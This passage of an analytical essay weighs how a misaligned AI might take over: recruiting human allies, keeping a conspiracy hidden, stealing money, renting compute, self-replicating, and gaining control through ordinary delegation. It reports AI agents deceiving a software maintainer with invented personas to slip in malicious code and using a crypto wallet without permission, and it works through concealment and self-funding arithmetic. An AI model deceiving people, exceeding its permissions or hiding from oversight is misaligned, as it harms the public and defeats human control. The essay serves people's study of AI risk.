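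Getting people to act seems to depend on different things from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs talk to British adults about real petitions, which participants could then sign with their own name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. Of the eight styles of argument tested, supplying information about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures rose mainly among those who had.

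Signing a petition takes a minute or two and carries little risk. The first experiment also included a task that took a little effort, in which participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to more demanding or riskier behaviour, or to unpaid participants. If the pattern does carry over, an AI looking for allies would do best among people whose goals are already close to its own.

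### An attempt to borrow authority

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking exercise. The report covers 122 runs on seven models, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

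In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source program. The program's maintainer decides which changes go in, and everyone who installs the program relies on that decision. The agent therefore needed the maintainer to approve the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas looking for résumé projects, noticed the change and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that the agent, using an invented name, replied that the change was harmless. It then created a second identity, supposedly an engineer in Germany, who agreed and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. Demir wondered whether his accusation was unfair, but he checked the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer refused the change for security reasons.

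AISI advises caution in interpreting this. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions had led it to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI also couldn't establish whether the agent thought it was dealing with real people or with a fictional test. But it found that several of the attempts failed narrowly, and only because a person was paying attention.

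A human attacker, or a group of them, has had more success with the same kind of target. Over more than two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz, a compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions containing a hidden backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it within weeks after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. The other people on the project knew Jia Tan only through text, so text was enough to win a position of trust. An AI agent could do the same work on many projects at once.

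A general's position is harder to get. Generals have colleagues who know their faces and a superior who can dismiss them. An AI can't become a general by sending good contributions, so it would have to win over, deceive or threaten someone who already is one. (Officials might also follow an AI's advice by choice, which requires no recruiting.)

### Loyalty, front men and frozen money

Fodor's other objections are about what happens once an AI has recruited people. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler changed the world mainly because large numbers of people followed their orders, and Fodor attributes this obedience to their presence, their oratory and what they had already accomplished. He finds it much less clear how an AI could inspire that loyalty through text or video. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal. It could pay people,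 but governments can freeze money. If it held territory, other countries could blockade it.

The reader who answered him on social skills pointed to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, said so publicly and lost his job. The reader argued that a sufficiently charismatic AI could rule over a group of people like Lemoine. Lemoine did risk his job for a chatbot, so an AI doesn't need a body to inspire devotion. But LaMDA had no plan for him to carry out, and fighting a police force would require far more devotion than risking a job.

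Great generals may also be the wrong comparison. The English East India Company had no personal presence, and its directors were in London, months from India by sea. In 1757, at Plassey, its officer Robert Clive led about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, against some 50,000 men under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who kept a large part of that army out of the battle. The Company won and put Mir Jafar on the throne. It had bargained for the use of a general's authority and paid its soldiers regular wages to face gunfire.

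Later events in Bengal support Fodor's view of front men. In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who built up an army and went to war with it. The Company defeated him because it had its own troops in Bengal, under officers it could trust. Franz von Papen had no comparable force in January 1933, when he helped make Hitler chancellor of Germany and became vice-chancellor, believing he could control Hitler. Papen was out of the government by the summer of 1934.

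An AI with no forces would be in Papen's position, and Karnofsky's arrangement gives its human ally extra power over it. Putting the headquarters in the ally's name hides the AI from the authorities, but the ally then owns the building and can cut off the electricity. An AI could reduce this danger by spreading itself over several sites with different owners, as Karnofsky also suggests, but then more people might give it away.

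How much freezing an AI's money would hurt it depends on the grade of service people give it. A government has to know whose money it is before it can freeze it, so an AI that worked through human owners would be fairly safe until somebody exposed it. After that, people who worked only for pay would leave when the pay stopped. Fodor cites Vladimir Putin, who has far more power than a new AI would have but still struggles against the resistance of other countries. Yet Putin has kept control of Russia through years of sanctions and frozen reserves. Such measures should work much better against an AI that still has to pay for each act of service than they have against Putin, whose soldiers and officials already obey him.

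### The conquistadors

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, offered three precedents for takeover by a small force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec Empire within two and a half years. Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca Empire with even fewer. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had completed his plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean.

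Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. In his view, the conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. They were also more skilled in strategy and diplomacy because of their experience in earlier conquests. He concludes that a takeover could look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

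Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI, objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war, and it and other diseases killed most of the population over the following years. Kokotajlo answered that even a 90% loss would have left the Spanish hopelessly outnumbered, and that disease had not helped Afonso. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command, and so far more than 90% of its power. Afonso had mostly taken ports, and Barnett did not think successful campaigns of that kind were rare. Other readers put more weight on horses and ships.

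For a while Kokotajlo added the qualification that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew it after reading three long histories, and in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Barnett's argument about the Incas seems stronger to me, because a civil war and an epidemic are conditions in which a few hundred outsiders can decide who wins. But that is only partly reassuring, since an AI could wait for such conditions or try to cause them through the kind of disruption it is good at.

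Native allies made up nearly all of the army with which Cortés took the Aztec capital. The most important of them, the Tlaxcalans, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and expected to gain from an Aztec defeat. Cortés did not have to inspire devotion in them, because they were already willing to die fighting the Aztecs. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a stranger can find allies who will take great risks, and it fits the finding that AI moves people to act mainly when they already agree.

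But Cortés also had 500 armed men with him who would die if he lost. The Tlaxcalans had fought these men before joining them and had seen what they could do. An AI with only a network connection would have to make its first alliance without any comparable force.

The conquistadors also tried to rule through the office of a captured emperor. By the usual account, Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in late 1519 and governed through him for several months. In the summer of 1520 the capital rose against the Spanish, Moctezuma died, and the Spanish fled with heavy losses. Pizarro gained more from the captured Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose subjects filled a room with gold for his ransom while his generals held back their armies. In both cases the captive was useful only while his subjects still treated him as their ruler.

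### How many people can keep the secret?

Until an AI has forces of its own, it probably has to hide, and every person it recruits might reveal its plan. Suppose each recruit has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. With *n* recruits, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.99*ⁿ*. That is 90% for 10 recruits, 37% for 100 and under 1% for 500.

If the 1% chance is per year, the length of time matters too. Ten recruits have the same chance of all keeping quiet for five years as fifty have for one year, about 61%. A headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes might need only a few owners, so it could stay hidden for a good while, but a conspiracy large enough to hold a country could not.

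The assumption of independence matters here too, and relaxing it helps the AI. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be good at choosing discreet people, in which case each recruit has a 0.1% chance of exposing it, or bad at it, in which case each has a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the plan now has a 53% chance of staying hidden with 100 recruits and a 30% chance with 500, mostly because of the case in which the AI chooses well.

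Recruits who don't know they are working for an AI change the calculation even more, because they have little to reveal. In another version of the 500-recruit example, only 10 know about the AI, and each has a 1% chance of exposing the plan. The other 490 think they work for an ordinary company, and each has a 0.01% chance of discovering and exposing it. The chance that the plan stays hidden is then 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9999⁴⁹⁰, or about 86%, compared with under 1% when everyone knew. If the unwitting recruits are ten times as likely to expose it, the chance falls to 55%.

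Mowshowitz thinks this matters less than people suppose, because he doesn't expect exposure to end the plan. He expects that people would argue about whether the AI was dangerous, companies that profited from it would defend it, and the AI would join the debate. By the time governments agreed to act, it would be running on too many machines to switch off. In July 2026, however, AISI stopped every run of its exercise within about an hour of discovering what its agent was doing, though that agent, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, was running on its tester's own computers.

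Ignorance also limits what a recruit will do. People who believe they work for a logistics company will move crates for years, but they have no reason to shoot at the police. People who stay loyal under risk normally know, or think they know, what they are fighting for. Recruiting someone who holds an office, such as a general, avoids part of this problem. The general's soldiers can face real danger in the belief that they are serving their country, and only the general needs to know about the AI. In the terms of the example, one person has a 1% chance of exposing the plan and thousands have almost none. This works as long as the orders look like ones a general would give, and the Soviet plotters of 1991 lost their soldiers once their orders no longer did.

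## Secret accumulation of money, computing power and equipment

Another reply to the sceptics is that an AI hiding behind a few human owners could gradually build up the assets they hold. It wouldn't have to jump from hacking to ruling, because each gain would fund the next. It could get money through theft or honest work, then rent computing power to run more copies of itself, which would bring in more money. Later it could use the surplus to buy property, then machines, and finally weapons, without anyone realising who the real buyer was.

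*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the first part of this chain as two loops. In the first, an agent earns enough to cover its computing, storage and fees, and keeps a reserve for weeks when it earns too little. In the second, once its savings pass a set amount, it rents another machine and starts a copy of itself there. Neither loop involves a factory or an army, so the later links in the chain require more than these two loops.

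| Link | What turns it into something physical | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Somebody accepts it for goods or work | Victims, exchanges, banks, police |
| Computing power | A company rents out machines, or somebody installs chips | Cloud companies, chip sellers, power companies |
| Property | A person or company signs for it | Sellers, tax offices, neighbours |
| Machines | Suppliers deliver them and technicians set them up | Suppliers, staff, safety inspectors |
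| Weapons | Factories make them, and somebody or something uses them | Customs officers, intelligence services, armies |

### What hacking alone can yield

Thefts by state hackers are the best available measure of how much money hacking can bring in. Around October 29, 2026, North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) puts the loss at about $6.3 billion. The previous record was the February 2025 theft from another exchange, Bybit, which came to $1.46 billion according to Gerut's *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (2026).

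The security company CertiK attributes 263 thefts between 2016 and early 2026, totaling $6.75 billion, to hackers linked to North Korea. The Binance theft brought in nearly as much, which was almost twice the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that all thieves took in 2025 (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*).

AI may already be helping with such thefts. Two of them in April 2026 brought in almost $600 million, and the forensics firm TRM Labs, cited in Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), thinks the attackers used AI to plan them. People ran those thefts and kept the proceeds, but after Zero Energy it is reasonable to assume that a misaligned AI could steal large sums for itself.

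Sceptics reply that governments can freeze stolen money, and the Binance case partly supports them. The US Secret Service says it was identifying and freezing funds within minutes. By November 23 the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, about 46% of the total lost. Very little of this has been returned to Binance. Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* reports a first recovery of about $27.8 million. But a thief can't spend frozen money, even if it hasn't been returned.

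The other $3.4 billion or so may be harder to reach. Some cryptocurrencies have an issuing company that can move them without the holder's consent, but others don't. CBS News reports in *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* that getting everything back won't be easy. Yet even very large holdings without an issuer can be seized. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. seizes $15 billion in bitcoin held by ‘pig butchering’ scammer*, describes a seizure more than twice the size of the Binance theft. ("Pig butchering" is a fraud in which the scammer wins the victim's trust before proposing a fake investment.) So freezing greatly reduces the gains from theft but doesn't eliminate them.

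North Korea has also relied on human traders and sellers to turn stolen cryptocurrency into goods. Indictments described by the U.S. Department of Justice accuse a representative of the country's Foreign Trade Bank of conspiring with cryptocurrency traders to buy goods for North Korea with stolen funds. North Korea already had a government, ports and weapons factories before it stole any cryptocurrency, so the money went to an army that already obeyed its leaders. The country has stolen about $13 billion in roughly ten years. The thefts have probably improved its weapons, but its leaders rule the same territory as before.

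### Whether AI agents can pay their own way

A theft of billions starts a worldwide investigation, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden might prefer to steal many small sums. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet without permission to pay the fees for testing an app. The wallet held test currency with little real-world value. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, OpenAI discovered this three months later, on September 25. One case proves little, but the delay is what we would expect if people mostly look for serious losses.

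In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined the slow route by asking what would limit a population of AI agents that spread without permission. METR had expected a strong barrier to stop such a population early, but it didn't find one. It concluded that the agents might multiply until they did the work of thousands or even millions of people, though it was very unsure how likely this was. It estimated that 5% of the market for one type of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

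Online crime as a whole is much larger than that one market. The FBI counted about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *American Crypto Fraud Topped $11 Billion in 2025, Shattering Records*. Five percent of those losses would be about $1 billion a year.

AI agents have so far done badly at earning money honestly. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, had a little over $60,000 of its $100,000 left after about five months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop had taken in around $20,000 and that the AI alone had cost about the same. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), so five months of rent adds another $37,500, before any wages.

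The company's café in Stockholm was also losing money in November 2026. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that the café's AI manager stopped ordering nearly all fresh food because unsold pastries had gone to waste over the summer. Lunchtime customers found the display case empty and walked out. Hobbyists who have given an agent a wallet and told it to cover its own costs have reported similar failures.

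These experiments may understate what a misaligned AI could earn. Luna is supposed to obey the law and treat its staff decently, and Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says more ruthless models made more profit in the company's tests. A shop with high rent is also a hard way to make money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions an agent that, without needing a shop, published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

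Whether an AI population grows depends on a simple ratio. Let *R* be what one copy takes in per year, *C* what it costs to run, and *f* the share of its takings that it loses to freezing, fees and fraud by others. If the AI spends everything that remains on computing, each copy this year pays for

(1 − *f*) × *R* / *C*

copies next year. The population grows when this number is above 1, and dies out when it is below 1.

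Suppose a copy needs one GPU, rented at $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. The blogging agent's $200 a week would come to about $10,000 a year even if that income lasted, so a population of such agents would shrink fast. If better agents each took in $40,000 a year and spent it all on renting GPUs, 100 copies would become about 6,700 in ten years. If authorities froze 46% of the takings, as they did after the Binance theft, the 100 copies would fall to about 14 over the same period.

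The same ratio shows why agents' past failures to earn a living are only weak evidence that later agents will fail. An agent that covers 80% of its costs is only slightly less able than one that covers 120%, but only the second can multiply. Models improve every few months and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling, so *R* is likely to rise and *C* to fall. Growth would slow later, because more agents would need more victims or customers and their crimes would become more conspicuous.

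The whole loop has been tested only in simulation. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that run file-sharing servers, collect payment in bitcoin and buy more servers. A person starts the first agent, and after that the network is controlled only by economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent. The developers ran the agents' actual code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a market for rented servers. This is a reasonable way to check that the software works, but it can't show how real server companies would react if they found that their customers were programs nobody was responsible for.

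### Computing power

Sceptics see the need for someone to own the chips an AI runs on as the weakest point in the takeover argument. CBS News quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, as saying that advanced chips are in limited supply, that governments restrict their distribution and export, and that an AI would need human help to greatly increase its access to them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this dependence is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The company behind a commercial model can cut off its users, and attackers who run an openly available model still have to pay for computing.

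Money eases this constraint considerably. At $3 an hour, the $1 billion a year from 5% of reported online crime would rent about 40,000 GPUs year-round, more than twice the number Meta used for the Llama 3 training described earlier. If each GPU ran one copy at the pace of a human worker, those 40,000 copies would be within METR's range of thousands to millions. The unfrozen $3.4 billion from Binance would rent about 130,000 GPUs for a year.

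Both figures assume that sellers would agree to sell. A provider with tens of thousands of GPUs to spare wants to know who its customer is, partly because of export rules. An AI could spread its orders over many providers, or buy chips and house them itself. But 40,000 GPUs, with their servers and cooling, draw about 55 megawatts, roughly as much as 45,000 American homes. The power company would notice a load of that size but might not find it suspicious, because an ordinary data centre looks the same from outside.

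The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite export restrictions. So scarcity and restrictions don't rule out a large secret cluster. But the smuggling also supports Thickstun's narrower point, because it relied on traders, front companies and people to receive the goods. An AI would need the same kinds of people, and recruits who hold property for it could do this work.

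In 2025 AISI tested whether seven models could get computing power and spread by themselves. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 families of tasks, such as making money, renting servers and moving to new machines. In 15 of the families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. The models were good at using server companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and worse at identity checks. AISI concluded that they could not yet do everything that replication requires.

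*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) compares RepliBench with another 2025 study, which provides weak evidence in the opposite direction. Neither study showed an AI keeping itself running without human help through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. According to the review, the gap between completing the separate tasks and completing the whole series is substantial.

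The review's two studies tested models that are now old. In the tests described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the success rate for models copying themselves to other machines rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder. Self-copying therefore no longer looks like the step that would stop an AI, although a copy would still have to avoid being removed by the machine's owner and earn enough to pay its running costs.

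The more lasting limit is relative size. AI companies and governments buy far more chips and can do so openly. Even some people who think a rogue population could survive expect that the world could shut it out of most of the GPU supply, and that its position would get worse as producers controlled their best chips more carefully. A hidden population of 40,000 copies would then face millions of copies working for people. This is reassuring only if those millions really do work for people, which Buterin's argument about defenders also assumed.

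### Property, machines and weapons

An AI with money can buy an office or a warehouse fairly easily if somebody can sign for it, but industrial capacity is harder to get. In 2024 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC put the cost of three planned factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. The whole Binance theft would pay for less than a third of one factory, and the unfrozen part for about a sixth. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, so $6.3 billion would cover a little over two days of it.

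Besides money, a secret chip factory would require equipment that very few companies can make. These companies know all their customers, and their engineers install and maintain the machines on site, so buying the equipment anonymously would be very hard.

If humanoid robots cost $20,000 each, $3.4 billion would buy 170,000 of them. That is more than companies currently make in a year, so the whole industry would notice the order. An AI that bought a few hundred would attract little attention. If they worked well enough, those robots could maintain a small data centre, but they couldn't replace its supply chain.

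A conqueror doesn't always have to match its opponent's spending, so comparisons with defence budgets can mislead. The Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, and United Nations monitors had estimated their income at $300 million to $1.6 billion a year. The United States had spent vastly more on the government they defeated. An AI with $3.4 billion would have had more money than the Taliban, but not their tens of thousands of fighters, who knew the country and were willing to die. Hacking can bring in enough money to take over a country if committed fighters are already there, but stolen money can't buy that kind of allegiance the way it buys computing time.

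Uncrewed weapons might change this. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each, so a large arsenal no longer has to cost as much as a fleet of fighter jets. But Ukraine made and used them openly, with its own soldiers and support from allied states, and they did not end the war. Neither side could hold a town with drones alone. An AI with robots that could patrol streets and guard buildings would be in a stronger position, but it would first have to obtain them.

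States have kept large projects secret for years. American intelligence officials believe that Syria started building a nuclear reactor in the desert around 2001, and Israel bombed it in 2007. But Syria controlled the land, the police and the border. An AI would be building on the territory of a government it didn't control, and that government could send an inspector or cut off the power.

An AI could avoid some of this by running a factory openly and hiding only its purpose. A company that makes delivery drones doesn't need to hide its building, staff or orders, and it can grow as long as it finds customers. But it would have to succeed as a business, which AI agents have so far been poor at, and it would still have to switch to weapons at some point. Inspectors and employees who had seen nothing wrong for years could notice the switch, but they might have little time to act before the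 weapons were first used.

The later steps of the covert route are therefore harder for an AI to complete than the early ones. Hacking can plausibly yield billions of dollars, which can plausibly rent a great deal of computing power. Building an independent industry or an army from there requires many more people and much more time, and the AI has to use things that other people can see. These last steps may still be possible, but anyone who relies on the covert route should explain them in particular, since evidence about theft and self-copying hardly bears on them.

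### Ability and starting equipment

All of this assumes that the AI starts with nothing. Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, separates an AI's cognitive capabilities, such as skill at hacking or design, from the "physical affordances it starts with", meaning the equipment it already controls. An AI in charge of a large robot army would not need to be especially clever to take over, but one confined to a server under heavy controls would need far more ability.

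Testing a model by itself therefore cannot show whether it is capable of a takeover. Zero Energy measures ability, whereas the sceptics' second premise, that an AI that can only hack has no hands, territory or supplies, is about equipment. The paper's findings and the premise can be true of one system at the same time. An AI could become more dangerous if somebody connected it to more machines, even if the model itself did not improve.

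Luna is a modest example. It has steadily lost money and forgotten its own attendance policy, yet Andon Labs provided it with a shop, a bank account and employees almost from the start. A far more capable AI that began on a stolen server would have to complete several steps in the chain to get as much.

The word "physical" makes the distinction slightly too narrow. Much of what Luna started with was legal or financial, such as the use of a lease and a corporate credit card, and these gave it the physical shop. Sienicki and Sienicki's list is better because it counts delegated authority separately from resources. The two sides also affect each other. An AI that rents more GPUs can run more copies and so solve problems it couldn't before, and a more capable AI can make better use of a few robots.

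With these corrections, the distinction shows that an AI has the least need for secrecy in acquiring machines and weapons. An AI that began with nothing would be most exposed when acquiring them, but their owners can put them under an AI's command by an ordinary decision. If a company lets an AI run its robot factory, or an army lets one direct its drones, the AI gains control of them without a theft for the police to investigate.

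## Control handed over through ordinary adoption

If people willingly put an AI in charge of machines and weapons, it might never need to seize anything. Duncan Sabien, in *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that MIRI published in March 2025, predicts that humans will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically", and will probably miss any chance to take them back. Such *delegation*, in which people choose to give an AI authority over a task or system, gets around the sceptics' second premise. For example, an AI that people have asked to run a port already has cranes, a budget and staff.

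### Competition, dependence and the off switch

Sabien starts from how companies already use AI. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy it used for cooling its servers by 40%. Developers have since connected advanced AIs to the open internet. Safety researchers used to assume that nobody would do this, and argued about how strictly developers would isolate such an AI. Customers now plug each new model into every tool and database they have, because it saves them money, and the best model gets the most work of this kind. So if an AI eventually becomes able to threaten humanity, Sabien expects it to be one that already runs much of the economy.

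Competition then rewards whoever checks their AI's recommendations less. Sabien imagines two investment firms that use equally good AIs for day trading. One has a team that asks the AI to explain each recommendation and runs tests before acting on it, while the other does whatever its AI recommends. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the firm that doesn't check makes far more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

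Firms that skip checks outgrow careful firms only if mistakes are rare or do little damage. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes when faulty software flooded the market with orders, and a rival took it over the following year. As an invented example, suppose careful firms grow by 20% a year and careless ones by 30%. Over ten years, a careful firm grows to 6.2 times its original size and a careless one to 13.8 times. If carelessness also brings a 10% chance of ruin each year, only 35% of careless firms survive the decade, and their average growth, counting the ruined ones as zero, falls to 4.8 times. In this example, careful firms do better on average whenever the yearly chance of ruin is above about 8%.

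AI becomes hard to remove once people depend on it. In another of Sabien's examples, a hospital that saves 100 lives a week adopts AI and starts saving 200. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a standard everybody had recently accepted, but people would now see the removal as killing 100 patients a week.

A general shutdown would also need agreement, and Sabien sees no authority that the American left and right would both trust, let alone one that Europe, Russia and China would trust too. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Switching off AI would cost far more, and many people wouldn't believe in the danger. Sabien therefore calls "we can just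 shut it down" a "fabricated option".

This claim is too strong. In spring 2020, governments told roughly half of humanity to stay at home because of COVID-19, at a cost of trillions of dollars and despite fierce disagreement among experts. Most copied their neighbours within a few weeks, without waiting for a world authority. However, they had already seen hospitals fill up in Wuhan and northern Italy. A lockdown also helps the country that imposes it even if others do nothing, whereas an AI that one country switches off can keep running in another. The example suggests that people can agree on very costly measures against a danger they can see, but it gives less reason to expect the same response to a danger without visible signs.

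### An AI that behaves well and waits

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI gains control through ordinary adoption. The AI behaves just like today's AIs. Some researchers find worrying signs inside it, but they find such signs in every AI, and nobody wants to lose to China, so the company spends six extra weeks on safety and then releases it. The AI takes most jobs and does most of the work for people who still have one, including senators. Armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories replace workers with robots, which build more robots. Robots outnumber people some time in the 2030s, or decades later for readers who expect slower progress. The AIs can then kill everyone by any method they choose and still keep their data centres running, because machines already do the mining, trucking and manufacturing. Alexander says *AI 2027* follows the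 same path.

Serious AI mistakes protected the careful trading firm by ruining competitors that had stopped checking their AI. If a misaligned AI made no serious mistakes until it was ready to take over, it would ruin none of those competitors, and they would keep outgrowing the firms that still checked it.

The AI that starts waiting would probably not be the one that acts, though, because companies now replace their best models every few months. An AI that wanted its goals to survive would need some influence over its successors. In Cotra's scenario, which Steckler quotes, the rogue swarm has this influence because it controls the company that develops the new models. An army that depended on the company's models would unknowingly be buying each new one from the swarm.

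An automated army would help such an AI even more than automated factories. Soldiers may refuse a crucial order, as they did in Moscow in 1991, but drones would carry out even a strange order unless somebody had designed them not to. This would be just as useful to a human who wants to stage a coup, so governments have their own reason to be careful about automating their forces.

The waiting path would take years, so it fits badly with the shortest forecasts. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects AI to match an AI company's staff at research some time in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Machines will not have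 replaced the world's soldiers and factory workers by then. Someone who expects a takeover in 2027 therefore has to explain how an AI could take over with the robots and weapons that exist now.

### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not assume a scheming AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't work without people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income, so companies have to please people and employ them. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is a large part of why governments came to offer schooling and political rights.

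If AI does the work, governments and companies no longer need people to do it, and people find it harder to steer them. A strike achieves little against an employer with no human workers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, so attempts to protect human influence in one area face pressure from the others. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but decide less and less. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

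States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Several of them give their citizens little say, although Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But even an oil monarchy needs human police and soldiers, so it has to keep at least some of its people content. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that no longer needs even human police and soldiers, and no such state has ever existed.

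Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the sceptics' complaint about missing mechanisms also applies to these slower stories. Jedlička grants that Kulveit and colleagues consider society as well as technology, but objects that every feedback loop in their account makes things worse, and that people in it hardly notice what is happening or organise against it. People have done both in the past. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a global and permanent loss of influence, but adoption would differ between the United States, China and the European Union because their laws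 and institutions differ.

Jedlička expects the conflict over superintelligence to start before one arrives. People who believe it is coming may strike, vote or riot, and so change whether it arrives at all. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity". Its outcome is uncertain, since a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and Jedlička doesn't rule out an attempted AI takeover in the meantime.

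This is a good objection to any story in which people drift into powerlessness without a struggle, but we can infer little from it about who would win. The machine-breakers lost after the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them, and the looms stayed. Kulveit and colleagues assume that a security force equipped with AI could contain a revolt, so resistance has its best chance before governments automate their police and armies.

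### Use and authority

How soon any of this could happen depends on how fast AI spreads. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect adoption in high-stakes work to take decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes much of their evidence to dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whom to insure, and most of these used statistical methods that are decades old. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

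The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their hospitals to adopt it. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. These figures are more than a year old and have surely risen. The group's argument depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. It concedes that industry has more barriers, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories.

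Both sides have mostly measured how much people use AI, but a takeover by delegation requires AI to have authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer, and the chatbot can't order drugs or dismiss a nurse. Heavy use can turn into authority, as when a busy official approves whatever the AI drafts, but usage surveys don't measure how often this happens.

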